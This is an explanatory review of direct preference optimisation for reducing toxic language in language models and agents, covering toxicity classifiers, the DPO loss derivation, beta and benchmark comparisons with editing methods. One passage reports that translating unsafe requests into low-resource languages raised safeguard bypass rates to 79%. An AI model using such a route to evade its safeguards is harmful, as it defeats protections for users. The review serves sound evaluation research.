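# Direct preference optimisation as a way to reduce toxic behaviour in language models and agents

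## What is toxic behaviour in a language model agent, and how is it measured?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts a language model after its main training, using pairs of replies to the same text, one marked preferred and the other rejected. It raises the model's probability of writing the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. If the rejected replies are insults, the model should become less insulting. Researchers have tried this on models that only continue a piece of text, and more recently on agents, which reread their own earlier conversations. Their results are hard to judge without knowing what counts as toxic and how accurately the software used to measure toxicity detects it.

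### Models, agents and stored text

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It reads a context, meaning everything put in front of it before it writes, and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole reply *y* to a context *x* is the product of these steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

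An insulting reply has some probability in almost any context. Training and changes to the context raise or lower that probability.

An agent here is a language model running in a loop with a store of text. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent reads the text visible to it and writes a message, and the system then adds that message to what later agents can read. The paper calls the stored text the state, which includes the raw transcript, memory summaries and retrieved documents. DPO changes the model's parameters, which are the internal numbers set by training, but not the state.

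In the experiments, agents wrote Reddit-style threads under posts from a politics forum. Some agents read the full transcript, while others read only the message they were answering and a running summary of under 80 words, which the model rewrote after every turn. A hostile message could reach a later agent by either route.

Downstream replies are those that come after a toxic message and may have been influenced by it. Wang and colleagues told one agent in each thread to be hostile and left its messages out of the downstream average, because its insults would have inflated the figure. They compared each thread with a matched one in which the same agent was constructive. Their two main measures of spread, the average downstream gap and the sub-threshold propagation gap, are both based on that comparison.

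### Toxic language is not the same as harmful help

Most of this research takes its definition of toxicity from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, which defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. This is broader than hate speech, which targets people for characteristics such as race or religion. The definition is also questionable. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds made people spend less time there, so toxicity seems to keep some readers as well as drive others away. They add that Jigsaw's public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, while its instructions to the people labelling comments accepted either.

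Harmful compliance, which means helping with a harmful request, is a different problem from toxic language. A model can politely draft a scam email, or swear at the user while refusing to draft one. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives an example of harm without rude words, in which an unknown adult tells a 13-year-old not to mention their chats to her mother.

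Researchers often group both problems under "safety", so readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about the other. Training a model not to insult people gives no direct reason to expect it to refuse to write a scam.

Research on harmful compliance usually reports an attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that obtain the unwanted behaviour. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English requests into languages with little training data. This raised the rate at which requests got past one widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. The unwanted behaviour is dangerous instructions in some studies and abusive language in others, so the rate means little unless the reader knows which was tested. A model that declined every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so studies also need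 to measure over-refusal, which is declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, as when a model will not explain how to kill a frozen computer process.

### Where toxic replies come from

Language models learn toxic language from the web pages they are trained on. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran a toxicity classifier over the training text of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that 4.3% of its roughly eight million documents were classed as toxic. The share was 2.1% in an open replica of similar size. These small shares were enough for GPT-2 to produce toxic text even without a prompt. In sets of 100 unprompted samples, the most toxic sample scored 0.65 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

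They also continued GPT-2's training on selected documents, and the results are better evidence that the training text causes the toxicity. In 25 attempts at continuing a harmless prompt, the original model produced at least one toxic continuation 48% of the time. Further training on non-toxic documents lowered this to 23%, and further training on toxic documents raised it to 77%.

A model's toxicity also depends on its prompt. Gehman and colleagues found that a model set to write in the style of Wikipedia was much less toxic than other models when unprompted, but almost as toxic when given prompts from the wider web. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a much larger Google model, likewise found that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prompt. This is a problem for agents, because an agent's prompt partly consists of text that it and other agents wrote earlier.

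### The measuring instruments

These experiments produce too many replies for people to read, so researchers score them with a toxicity classifier. This is a smaller model, trained on comments that people have labelled, that gives each text a score between 0 and 1. Studies commonly count a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher.

For years the standard tool for measuring toxicity was Perspective API, a free web service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw will end the service after 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to an alternative, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets. The archive preserves a baseline for old results, but nobody will be able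 to score a new model's replies on the same scale after the service ends.

Detoxify, from the content-moderation company Unitary, is the most widely used open alternative, and several of the DPO studies rely on it. Anyone can download a fixed copy, which a provider cannot change or withdraw. According to Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta* page, Detoxify's models were trained on comments from three public Jigsaw competitions, each rated by up to ten people. The original model reached an AUC of 0.986 on the first competition's test. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

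The text that a classifier scores usually comes from prompting the model with RealToxicityPrompts, a test set by Gehman and colleagues. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, spread evenly over four bands of toxicity, and cut each in half. The model under test gets the first half and writes its own ending. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 endings per prompt and reported the average score of each prompt's most toxic ending and the share of prompts with at least one ending that scored 0.5 or above. For GPT-3, the most toxic endings to harmless prompts scored 0.52 on average, and half of these prompts led to at least one toxic ending.

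Much of the DPO work uses only a "challenge" subset of prompts that drew very toxic endings from every unmodified model in the original study. Gehman and colleagues counted 1,225 of these prompts, while *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) used 1,199. That paper scored one ending per prompt, produced by always choosing the likeliest next token, and used Detoxify instead of Perspective. Its four models averaged between 0.49 and 0.55 before any DPO. These averages aren't comparable with GPT-3's 0.52, which is based on the worst of 25 endings to easy prompts.

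Low toxicity is also easy to get by breaking the model, because gibberish insults nobody. The standard check is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. If it gives the *n* tokens of a passage the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

log perplexity = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + … + log pₙ)

and lower is better. One result from Yang and colleagues shows why the check is needed. They tried a technique that edits a model's internal signals while it writes, and at one setting it cut the toxicity of Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, from 0.496 to 0.116. Log perplexity on Wikipedia text went from 1.94 to 5.82. With natural logarithms, that takes the model from hesitating between about 7 equally likely tokens at each step to hesitating between more than 300. A second quality check, an F1 score based on word overlap with real Wikipedia sentences, slipped only from 0.225 to 0.200 and would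 hardly have raised an alarm by itself.

### How reliable the classifiers are

*RealToxicityPrompts* reports that three of its authors, judging 100 web documents by hand, agreed with Perspective 88% of the time. Agreement fell to 80% on 100 texts written by GPT-2. Both samples are small, but the GPT-2 result is more relevant here because it concerns text written by a language model.

Single words cause many of the errors. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* reports that Detoxify gives "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" a toxicity score of 99.70%, but only 0.05% without the word "stupid". Names of groups have caused similar errors. An early version of Perspective gave "I am a gay black woman" a score of 87%. Jigsaw ran its second competition to reduce this bias, and one of the Detoxify models comes from that competition.

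Dialect is another source of error. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, used Detoxify's original model to score 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. The scores averaged 0.279 and 0.148 respectively. Nobody had checked which tweets were abusive, so some of the gap could reflect differences in content rather than dialect. *Not Safe for All* (2026) largely avoids this problem by rewriting the same prompts in different dialects. A text filter for image generators wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in Standard American English and 32.4% of their African American English versions, but the rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English. This filter differs from those used in DPO studies, so the result supports the general concern about dialect more than any particular correction to those studies' scores.

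Hostility expressed without hostile words is probably the most serious measurement gap for research on agents. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) reported a 2024 audit of five commercial moderation services, including Perspective. In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues published a test of an open toxicity classifier and two families of guard models, which are language models built to screen requests and replies. Their English test pairs implicit hate with deliberately tricky harmless text, such as people quoting abuse to condemn it.

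| Classifier | Test material | Harmless text flagged | Hateful text missed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | Explicit hate, long comments | 3.3% | 20.9% | Hartmann and colleagues, 2025 |
| Perspective API | Explicit hate, short posts | 42.3% | 20.6% | Hartmann and colleagues, 2025 |
| Perspective API | Implicit hate, partly machine-written | 1.2% | 75.4% | Hartmann and colleagues, 2025 |
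| Open toxicity classifier at 0.5 | Implicit hate and harmless look-alikes | 51.8% | 42.1% | Sabadin and colleagues |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | Implicit hate and harmless look-alikes | 26.2% | 8.6% | Sabadin and colleagues |
| PolyGuard | Implicit hate and harmless look-alikes | 60.7% | 0.7% | Sabadin and colleagues |

The guard models miss much less, although PolyGuard does so by flagging most of the harmless text as well. Neither was designed to moderate hate speech, so the comparison is a little unfair.

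Perspective missed three quarters of the implicitly hateful texts, yet its AUC on the same material was 0.83. The hateful texts usually scored higher than the harmless ones, but most fell below the cut-off. A study that reports only the share of replies scoring above 0.5 leaves out this difference in scores.

It is also unclear what a Perspective score of 0.5 means. Gehman and colleagues read the score as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann and colleagues object that the calibration assumed an equal mix of toxic and harmless comments, which no real forum resembles. The scale has also changed over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. Toxicity figures from different years are therefore not comparable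 unless someone has rescored the older text.

Using the same classifier to compare replies from before and after training is safer. If Detoxify overrates the toxicity of a dialect by the same amount in both sets of replies, the error largely cancels. The error does not cancel if training changes the kind of hostility, for instance from swearing to cold contempt, because the toxicity score would improve even though a person in the conversation might not notice any improvement.

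### When one classifier both selects and grades

Researchers often use the same classifier to help choose the training data, which makes that risk worse. Wang and colleagues built their DPO pairs from matched threads, with the reply from the neutral thread as preferred and the reply from the toxic thread as rejected. They kept a pair only if Detoxify scored the rejected reply more than 0.1 above the preferred one. About 68% of the candidates passed, leaving about 4,000 pairs. They then used Detoxify again to score the trained model's replies.

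If a rejected reply is contemptuous but contains no flagged words, Detoxify scores it near zero. The gap between its score and the preferred reply's is then too small, so the pair is dropped, while a pair with a swear word in the rejected reply is kept. As a result, the model is trained on many examples of offensive vocabulary and few of contempt, and the test used to evaluate it also detects contempt poorly. Even a large fall in its toxicity score may not show whether the model has become more civil or only avoids flagged words.

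The problem is milder here because Detoxify was used only to filter the pairs, and the matched threads determined which reply was preferred. Hartmann and colleagues describe more circular setups in earlier work, where Perspective both supplied the training labels and scored the models trained on them. Replacing one of the two classifiers with the other only partly solves the problem, because Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and so reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

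Wang and colleagues accept that their results need checking with other classifiers and with human judgement. People can be much better than classifiers at telling hateful text from harmless text. On the English cases where the open toxicity classifier was barely better than chance at ranking hateful text above harmless text (AUC 0.52), Sabadin and colleagues put the balanced accuracy of individual human annotators (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases) at 0.99. That figure somewhat overstates the annotators' accuracy, because the test's makers had kept only cases where most annotators agreed with the official label.

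## How does DPO make a toxic reply less likely?

DPO computes a number, the loss, for each preference pair, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. A pair's loss falls as the civil reply becomes more likely relative to the toxic one, compared with when training began. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives this loss from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains one model to score replies and then trains the language model to write replies that score highly. The derivation shows why DPO needs a reference model and a setting called beta, and what DPO leaves uncontrolled.

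### The best policy for a given reward

Suppose every reply *y* to a context *x* has a reward r(x, y), a number that is higher for replies people like better. A policy trained only to earn reward can collapse onto a few high-scoring replies, or drift into strange text that the scoring model was never trained to judge. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before this training. With P for the policy's probabilities and P₀ for the reference model's, the goal is to maximise the average of

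r(x, y) − β × log( P(y | x) / P₀(y | x) )

over the contexts in the data and the replies that the policy writes. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the policy and the reference model are identical. Beta (β) sets the price of moving away.

This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by β and flipping the sign turns it into minimising the average of

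log( P(y | x) / [P₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)] )

The part in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1 over all replies. Dividing it by its own total, Z(x), makes it one. The quantity to minimise is then the KL divergence between the policy and this new distribution, minus log Z(x), which the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions match, so the best policy is

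P⋆(y | x) = P₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by a factor that grows with the reply's reward. If β is 0.1 and the reward for a civil reply is 0.3 higher than for an insult, the odds of the civil reply against the insult rise by a factor of e³, or about 20.

Nobody can use this formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token replies.

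### From rewards to preference pairs

Rafailov and colleagues got around this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

r(x, y) = β × log( P⋆(y | x) / P₀(y | x) ) + β × log Z(x)

The sum Z(x) is still there, but it drops out when the data consist of choices between two replies. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, assumes that the chance of someone choosing reply y⁺ over reply y⁻ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

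Pr(y⁺ chosen over y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

If two replies have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The reply with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the difference is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2. Both replies answer the same context, so β × log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding an amount that depends only on the context to the rewards changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

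The last step is to put the policy in training where the unknown best policy stood. The formula then gives the probability of each recorded choice, and training makes those choices as probable as it can. For one pair, the DPO loss is

L = −log σ(β × Δ)

where

Δ = [log P(y⁺ | x) − log P₀(y⁺ | x)] − [log P(y⁻ | x) − log P₀(y⁻ | x)]

The margin Δ measures how much the probability of the preferred reply, y⁺, has risen relative to that of the rejected reply, y⁻, compared with the reference model. For detoxification, y⁺ is the civil reply and y⁻ is the toxic one.

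### What one training step does

The gradient of the loss shows how a small change to each parameter would alter it. For one pair it is

−β × σ(−β × Δ) × [ ∇ log P(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log P(y⁻ | x) ]

where ∇ means "the gradient of". Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which cancels the minus sign at the front.

The term in square brackets moves the parameters in the direction that makes the civil reply more likely and the toxic reply less likely. The factor σ(−β × Δ) is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that the formula currently gives to the wrong choice. It starts at 0.5 for every pair, rises towards 1 if the model shifts towards the toxic reply, and shrinks towards 0 as the margin Δ grows, so pairs that the model already separates well have little influence. Beta also multiplies the whole step.

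The weight matters because a log-probability has no lower limit, and without the weight training could keep pushing it down indefinitely. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, an older method that raises the log-probability of one reply and lowers that of the other without this weight. The resulting summaries of Reddit posts broke down into the word "when" repeated dozens of times.

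### How this differs from RLHF with PPO

RLHF usually uses an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Developers first train a reward model on the preference pairs, using the same Bradley–Terry formula. The policy then generates replies, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the policy in small, limited steps before the next round. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that PPO also needs a critic, another model that estimates expected reward, which takes more memory and computation. Some newer reinforcement learning methods don't use a critic.

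DPO needs neither a reward model nor a critic, and the policy generates no text during training. The program only computes the log-probabilities of two fixed replies under the policy and the reference model. The reference model's values never change, so the program can compute them once and store them.

One of the original DPO experiments closely resembles detoxification. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, and used a sentiment classifier both to choose the preferred replies and to grade the results. This was reasonable because they wanted to know how well each method optimises a known target. At every distance from the reference model, DPO got more reward than PPO, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores. In a second experiment, on summarising Reddit posts, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time with GPT-4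 as the judge, against 57% for PPO's. The largest models had 6 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about how the two methods compare on much larger models.

### A worked example

This invented example uses one pair of replies, with β set to 0.1. The reference model gives the clean reply a log-probability of −40 and the toxic reply −38, so the toxic reply starts out about 7.4 times as likely as the clean one. The policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. The table compares this starting point with three possible results of training.

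| State of the model | Clean reply | Toxic reply | Margin Δ | Scaled margin β × Δ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Clean reply gains, toxic reply falls | −39 | −48 | 11 | 1.1 | 0.287 |
| Both replies fall | −45 | −54 | 11 | 1.1 | 0.287 |
| Toxic reply falls slightly | −40 | −39 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.644 |

In the second row, training has gone as intended. The clean reply has gained 1 and the toxic reply has lost 10, so the margin is 11. The clean reply is about 8,100 times more likely than the toxic one. The weight in the gradient has halved, from 0.5 to 0.25, so this pair has less influence on the next step.

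The third row has the same loss, although the clean reply's log-probability has fallen by 5, making it about 148 times less likely than before training. The toxic reply's log-probability has fallen by 16, so the margin is still 11. The loss depends only on this margin, not on how likely the clean reply is or which other replies gain the probability that these two have lost. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this fall in the preferred reply's probability "likelihood displacement", and it can do real damage.

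In the last row the loss has improved, but the toxic reply is still 2.7 times as likely as the clean one. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that DPO compares the ratio of each reply's probability to its probability under the reference model, and that this ratio can be higher for the clean reply even when the toxic reply is more likely. A developer therefore can't tell from the loss alone which reply the model is more likely to produce.

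Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, treat this last case as a serious flaw. They argue that DPO and RLHF have the same goal only if the best policy under RLHF makes the preferred reply more likely than the rejected one. In the example, the clean reply's reward must therefore exceed the toxic reply's by more than 0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means that more than 55% of people would choose the clean reply. If β were 1, the figure would be 88%. They add that the shrinking gradient can stall training before the clean reply becomes more likely than the toxic one.

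Their argument about equivalence seems too strong. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that DPO and RLHF share a best policy whenever choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, but their proof does not require that policy to favour the preferred reply. If the reference model favours insults strongly enough, RLHF's best policy will favour them too. The trap also looks mild here, since the weight would fall only from 0.5 to 0.45 by the time the two replies were equally likely. It would be more serious with a larger beta or a reference model that favoured the toxic reply more strongly. The practical warning still holds, and developers can act on it by tracking the log-probability of each reply as well as the loss.

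### Replies and contexts outside the training data

A log-probability of −40 corresponds to about 4 chances in a billion billion, so the model would almost never write that exact clean reply, or that exact insult. Lowering the probability of one particular insult is useful only because the same parameters produce many similar ones, which should become less likely too. The loss does not guarantee this, because it is an average over only the contexts and replies in the training data. Any effect on other contexts and replies depends on how the model generalises.

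PPO can use a somewhat wider range of prompts than DPO, because it can train on prompts for which nobody has labelled any replies. Rafailov and colleagues tested whether this gave PPO an advantage on unfamiliar material by giving news articles to models trained to summarise Reddit posts. With both models always choosing the most likely next token, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's. Rafailov and colleagues call this initial evidence and say a more thorough study is needed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues cite a later, less favourable result from 2024, in which Lin and others found that the reward implied by a DPO model generalises significantly worse to new kinds of data than a separately trained reward model.

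Neither result is about whether a model stays civil in a hostile context. News articles differ from Reddit posts, but they don't contain insults aimed at the model summarising them. If an agent will read hostile transcripts, the direct approach is to include hostile contexts in the training pairs, as Wang and colleagues did.

### What beta does

In RLHF's objective, β sets how strongly training penalises the model for moving away from the reference model, so researchers usually expect a smaller β to allow more drift. The DPO loss seems to confirm this, since reaching a loss of 0.287 takes a margin of 11 when β is 0.1 but only 2.2 when β is 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts.

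But beta also multiplies the gradient, so a very small beta slows training. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with several values of beta and the same learning rate. With a beta of 0.0005, the model barely changed. Its final KL divergence from the reference model was highest, at 0.83 per token, with a beta of 0.002, and fell to 0.54 with a beta of 0.01.

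Kruzhilov's explanation is that training in effect stops once the gradient for a pair falls below some small tolerance τ. Setting β × σ(−β × Δ) equal to τ gives the margin at which this happens:

Δ = (1/β) × log(β/τ − 1)

If β is below 2τ, training makes no real progress. The final margin is largest when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks at higher values. These runs used plain gradient descent. Language models usually train with adaptive optimisers, which rescale each step and hide part of the effect, although Kruzhilov still found it at very small values of β.

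Loss values are also hard to compare between runs that use different betas. The loss depends only on the product β × Δ, so a loss of 0.287 can come from a large change to the model with a small beta, or a small change with a large beta. Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose divergence from the reference model differed several-fold. A lower loss at a different beta does not by itself show that a model separates civil from toxic replies any better.

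Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, varied beta when training Llama-3.1 to refuse harmful requests. At a beta of 0.01, the quality of the model's replies collapsed, so its attack success rate was no longer a meaningful measure of safety. They also found that changing beta did not predictably limit drift from the reference model, so measuring the drift directly is safer than inferring it from beta. They cite earlier work in which DPO did best with beta near 0.1, which makes 0.1 a sensible starting value, but the best value also depends on the optimiser and the learning rate.

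### IPO and SafeDPO

Preference data about insults tend to be one-sided, because the civil reply wins every time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that this is a problem for DPO. Under Bradley–Terry, a reply that always wins must have an infinitely higher reward, so the best policy gives the losing reply a probability of zero, whatever the value of beta. With only a few labels, a preference can look certain even if one person in five would disagree. RLHF is partly protected because its reward model never reaches infinite rewards in practice, but DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks that protection. As an insult's probability approaches zero, which a developer may want, the penalty that should stop the rest of the model's behaviour from changing also weakens.

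Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the DPO loss with (Δ − 1/(2β))², so training moves Δ towards a fixed margin of 1/(2β), which would be 5 in the worked example.

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds a safe-or-unsafe label to each reply. If only the preferred reply in a pair is unsafe, the method swaps the two so that the safe reply becomes the preferred one. It drops pairs in which both replies are unsafe, and it can require a wider margin between safe and unsafe replies.

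## How much toxicity does DPO remove on ordinary test prompts?

In the simplest test, used with RealToxicityPrompts, a classifier scores the toxicity of a model's short completions of single prompts. There are no follow-up turns, and the prompts are not rewritten to get around the model's training. Two recent studies ran this test on a total of 11 models, and plain DPO lowered the average toxicity score by between 13% and 59%. Several rival methods lowered it more, although some of those comparisons are less fair than they look.

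### The GPT-2 Large comparison

Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, collected RealToxicityPrompts results for 12 versions of GPT-2 Large, including the unmodified one. The most toxic ending to each prompt scored 0.385 on average for the unmodified model and 0.180 after DPO. The share of prompts that led to at least one toxic ending fell from 25.4% to 2.6%. The same table gives average scores of 0.218 for PPO and 0.196 for Quark, another reinforcement learning method. GPT-2 Large dates from 2019 and, with about 800 million parameters, is tiny by current standards, but it is still useful because researchers have tried so many detoxification methods on it.

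DPO ranks first in the table, but the ranking is doubtful because the table probably mixes scores from different years. Two older methods score worse than the unmodified model, even though one of them, further training on non-toxic text, lowered toxicity when Gehman and colleagues tried it. The PPO and Quark figures match those in the 2022 paper that introduced Quark, where unmodified GPT-2 Large scored 0.527. Measured from that starting point, PPO removed 59% of the toxicity and Quark 63%, while DPO removed 53% from its lower starting point. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, reran and rescored every rival method in their own tests because Perspective's scores change over time.

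DPO also made the text more repetitive. Dist-2, a common measure of diversity that counts the distinct two-word sequences in a model's endings relative to their length, fell from 0.87 to 0.76. Yidou-Weng and colleagues suspect that such models have come to produce only a narrow range of safe text. They do not report where the preference pairs came from, so it is hard to tell whether the method or the data caused the drop. Their own method leaves GPT-2 unchanged and uses a small statistical model to steer it away from words likely to lead to toxic text. It had a toxicity score of 0.152 and a dist-2 of 0.85, and made generation 14% slower.

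DPO's score, at least, seems reliable, because Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) got almost the same result in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via the Diversity of Toxic Samples* when they trained GPT-2 Large on different preference pairs. The model's average worst toxicity score fell from 0.357 to 0.181. Its dist-2, a measure of diversity, stayed at 0.93, so DPO does not always reduce diversity.

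### More varied toxic replies

Zhao and colleagues had each model write its own preference pairs for 500 prompts. For plain DPO, they instructed the model to continue each prompt toxically and used the result as the rejected reply. The preferred reply was an ordinary continuation that two safety classifiers had classified as safe.

Their own method, DivDetox, prompts for 11 kinds of harmful reply, from violent crime to breaches of privacy, and pairs each preferred reply with seven rejected ones. It gives extra weight to the most toxic replies and words, and adds a separate penalty for moving away from the reference model.

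Each of the 5,000 test prompts was given 25 endings of up to 20 tokens. The table shows the Perspective score of the most toxic ending for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. It also shows Llama-3-8B's perplexity on the endings, which estimates how natural they are.

| Model | Toxicity before | After DPO | After DivDetox | Perplexity before | Perplexity after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.357 | 0.181 | 0.160 | 25.8 | 30.7 |
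| Pythia-1.4B | 0.353 | 0.171 | 0.096 | 25.8 | 24.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.351 | 0.144 | 0.130 | 21.3 | 25.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.357 | 0.269 | 0.138 | 19.6 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.347 | 0.289 | 0.099 | 7.9 | 8.3 |

Plain DPO roughly halved the toxicity score on the three smaller models but cut it by only 25% on Pythia-6.9B and 17% on Llama-3-8B. The smaller reductions may not be due to model size, because Zhao and colleagues ran DPO on those two models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. DivDetox changed some of the original parameters in every layer, so its large lead on the bigger models may come partly from this difference as well as from its more varied replies.

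Tests on Pythia-1.4B help show which parts of DivDetox reduced toxicity. With one rejected reply per prompt instead of seven, it scored 0.153, close to plain DPO's 0.171. Asking for 11 kinds of harm made little difference on these prompts, since a single general instruction to be toxic gave 0.099 instead of 0.096. The source of the rejected replies mattered more. When other models generated them, the score rose to between 0.124 and 0.139, which suggests that training works best on rejected replies from the model being trained. Zhao and colleagues also tried updating all the parameters with no penalty for drift. Toxicity fell further, to 0.059, but perplexity rose from 24.7 to 44.6.

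The two classifiers that filtered the training pairs also graded the results, which is the circularity described earlier. As a check, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 5,000 endings from each model, and both methods still reduced the share classed as unsafe. For GPT-2 Large, the share fell from 24.8% before training to 13.6% with DPO and 9.5% with DivDetox. For Llama-3-8B, it fell from 22.7% to 19.8% with DPO and 4.0% with DivDetox.

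They also asked the models questions, such as how to steal a neighbour's pet. On these, DPO reduced GPT-2 Large's toxic language much more than its harmful help. Perspective found at least one toxic reply in five attempts for 19.8% of the questions before DPO and 1.7% after. Llama Guard 2, a guard model that takes the question into account, found at least one unsafe reply for 57.0% of the questions before DPO and 46.2% after. GPT-4o's ratings showed a bigger improvement, with 51.2% of individual replies judged unsafe before DPO and 24.4% after.

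### Editing the toxicity out

Some researchers skip preference training and edit the model's parameters directly. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, Dey and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, ProFS, which involves no training. ProFS runs pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through a model and records how its internal signals differ. It then finds the few directions in which these differences are largest, and alters the parameters so that they can no longer add anything to the signals in those directions.

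Uppaal and colleagues found that ProFS needs fewer pairs than DPO and is less affected by mislabelled ones. The second advantage arises largely because swapping the labels on a pair only reverses the direction of the difference between the two sentences. The difference still lies along the same line, so ProFS can still find it. In DPO, a swapped pair trains the model to prefer the toxic sentence.

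Duan, Yin and colleagues argue in *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) that ProFS picks up noise because it looks for toxic directions separately in each layer, and some layers carry little information about toxicity. Their method, GLOSS, pools candidate directions from all layers, ranks them by how strongly they promote words on a list of obscenities, and removes only the top few. In Qwen3-8B, it removed 8 of 4,096 dimensions.

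The comparison of both editing methods with DPO used about 1,200 of the RealToxicityPrompts challenge prompts, and Detoxify scored the first 10 tokens of each continuation. DPO used 2,000 pairs and the editing methods used 500. Perplexity here is the standard kind, measured on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Toxicity before | DPO | ProFS | GLOSS | Perplexity before | DPO | ProFS | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
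| Qwen3-4B | 0.471 | 0.368 | 0.277 | 0.262 | 11.85 | 12.85 | 14.67 | 14.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.392 | 0.317 | 0.253 | 10.60 | 11.28 | 12.47 | 11.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 | 0.292 | 0.227 | 0.214 | 9.67 | 9.92 | 10.75 | 10.14 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.427 | 0.275 | 0.296 | 0.245 | 9.71 | 10.71 | 11.59 | 11.16 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 0.424 | 0.291 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 15.76 | 15.16 | 18.76 | 17.37 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.374 | 0.283 | 13.24 | 13.96 | 14.53 | 14.27 |

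GLOSS removed the most toxicity from all six models. Duan and colleagues also write that both editing methods, GLOSS and ProFS, substantially outperform DPO. That is too strong for ProFS, because DPO removed more toxicity than ProFS from Llama 3.1-8B and GPT-J. DPO also did less damage than either editing method, with lower perplexity on all six models.

The data-efficiency result is clearer. On Qwen3-8B, GLOSS trained on 100 pairs scored 0.384, slightly better than DPO with 2,000, although its perplexity was 14.22. On Llama 3.1-8B, GLOSS needed about 200 pairs to match DPO. Duan and colleagues did not try DPO with fewer pairs, so DPO's score might also level off early.

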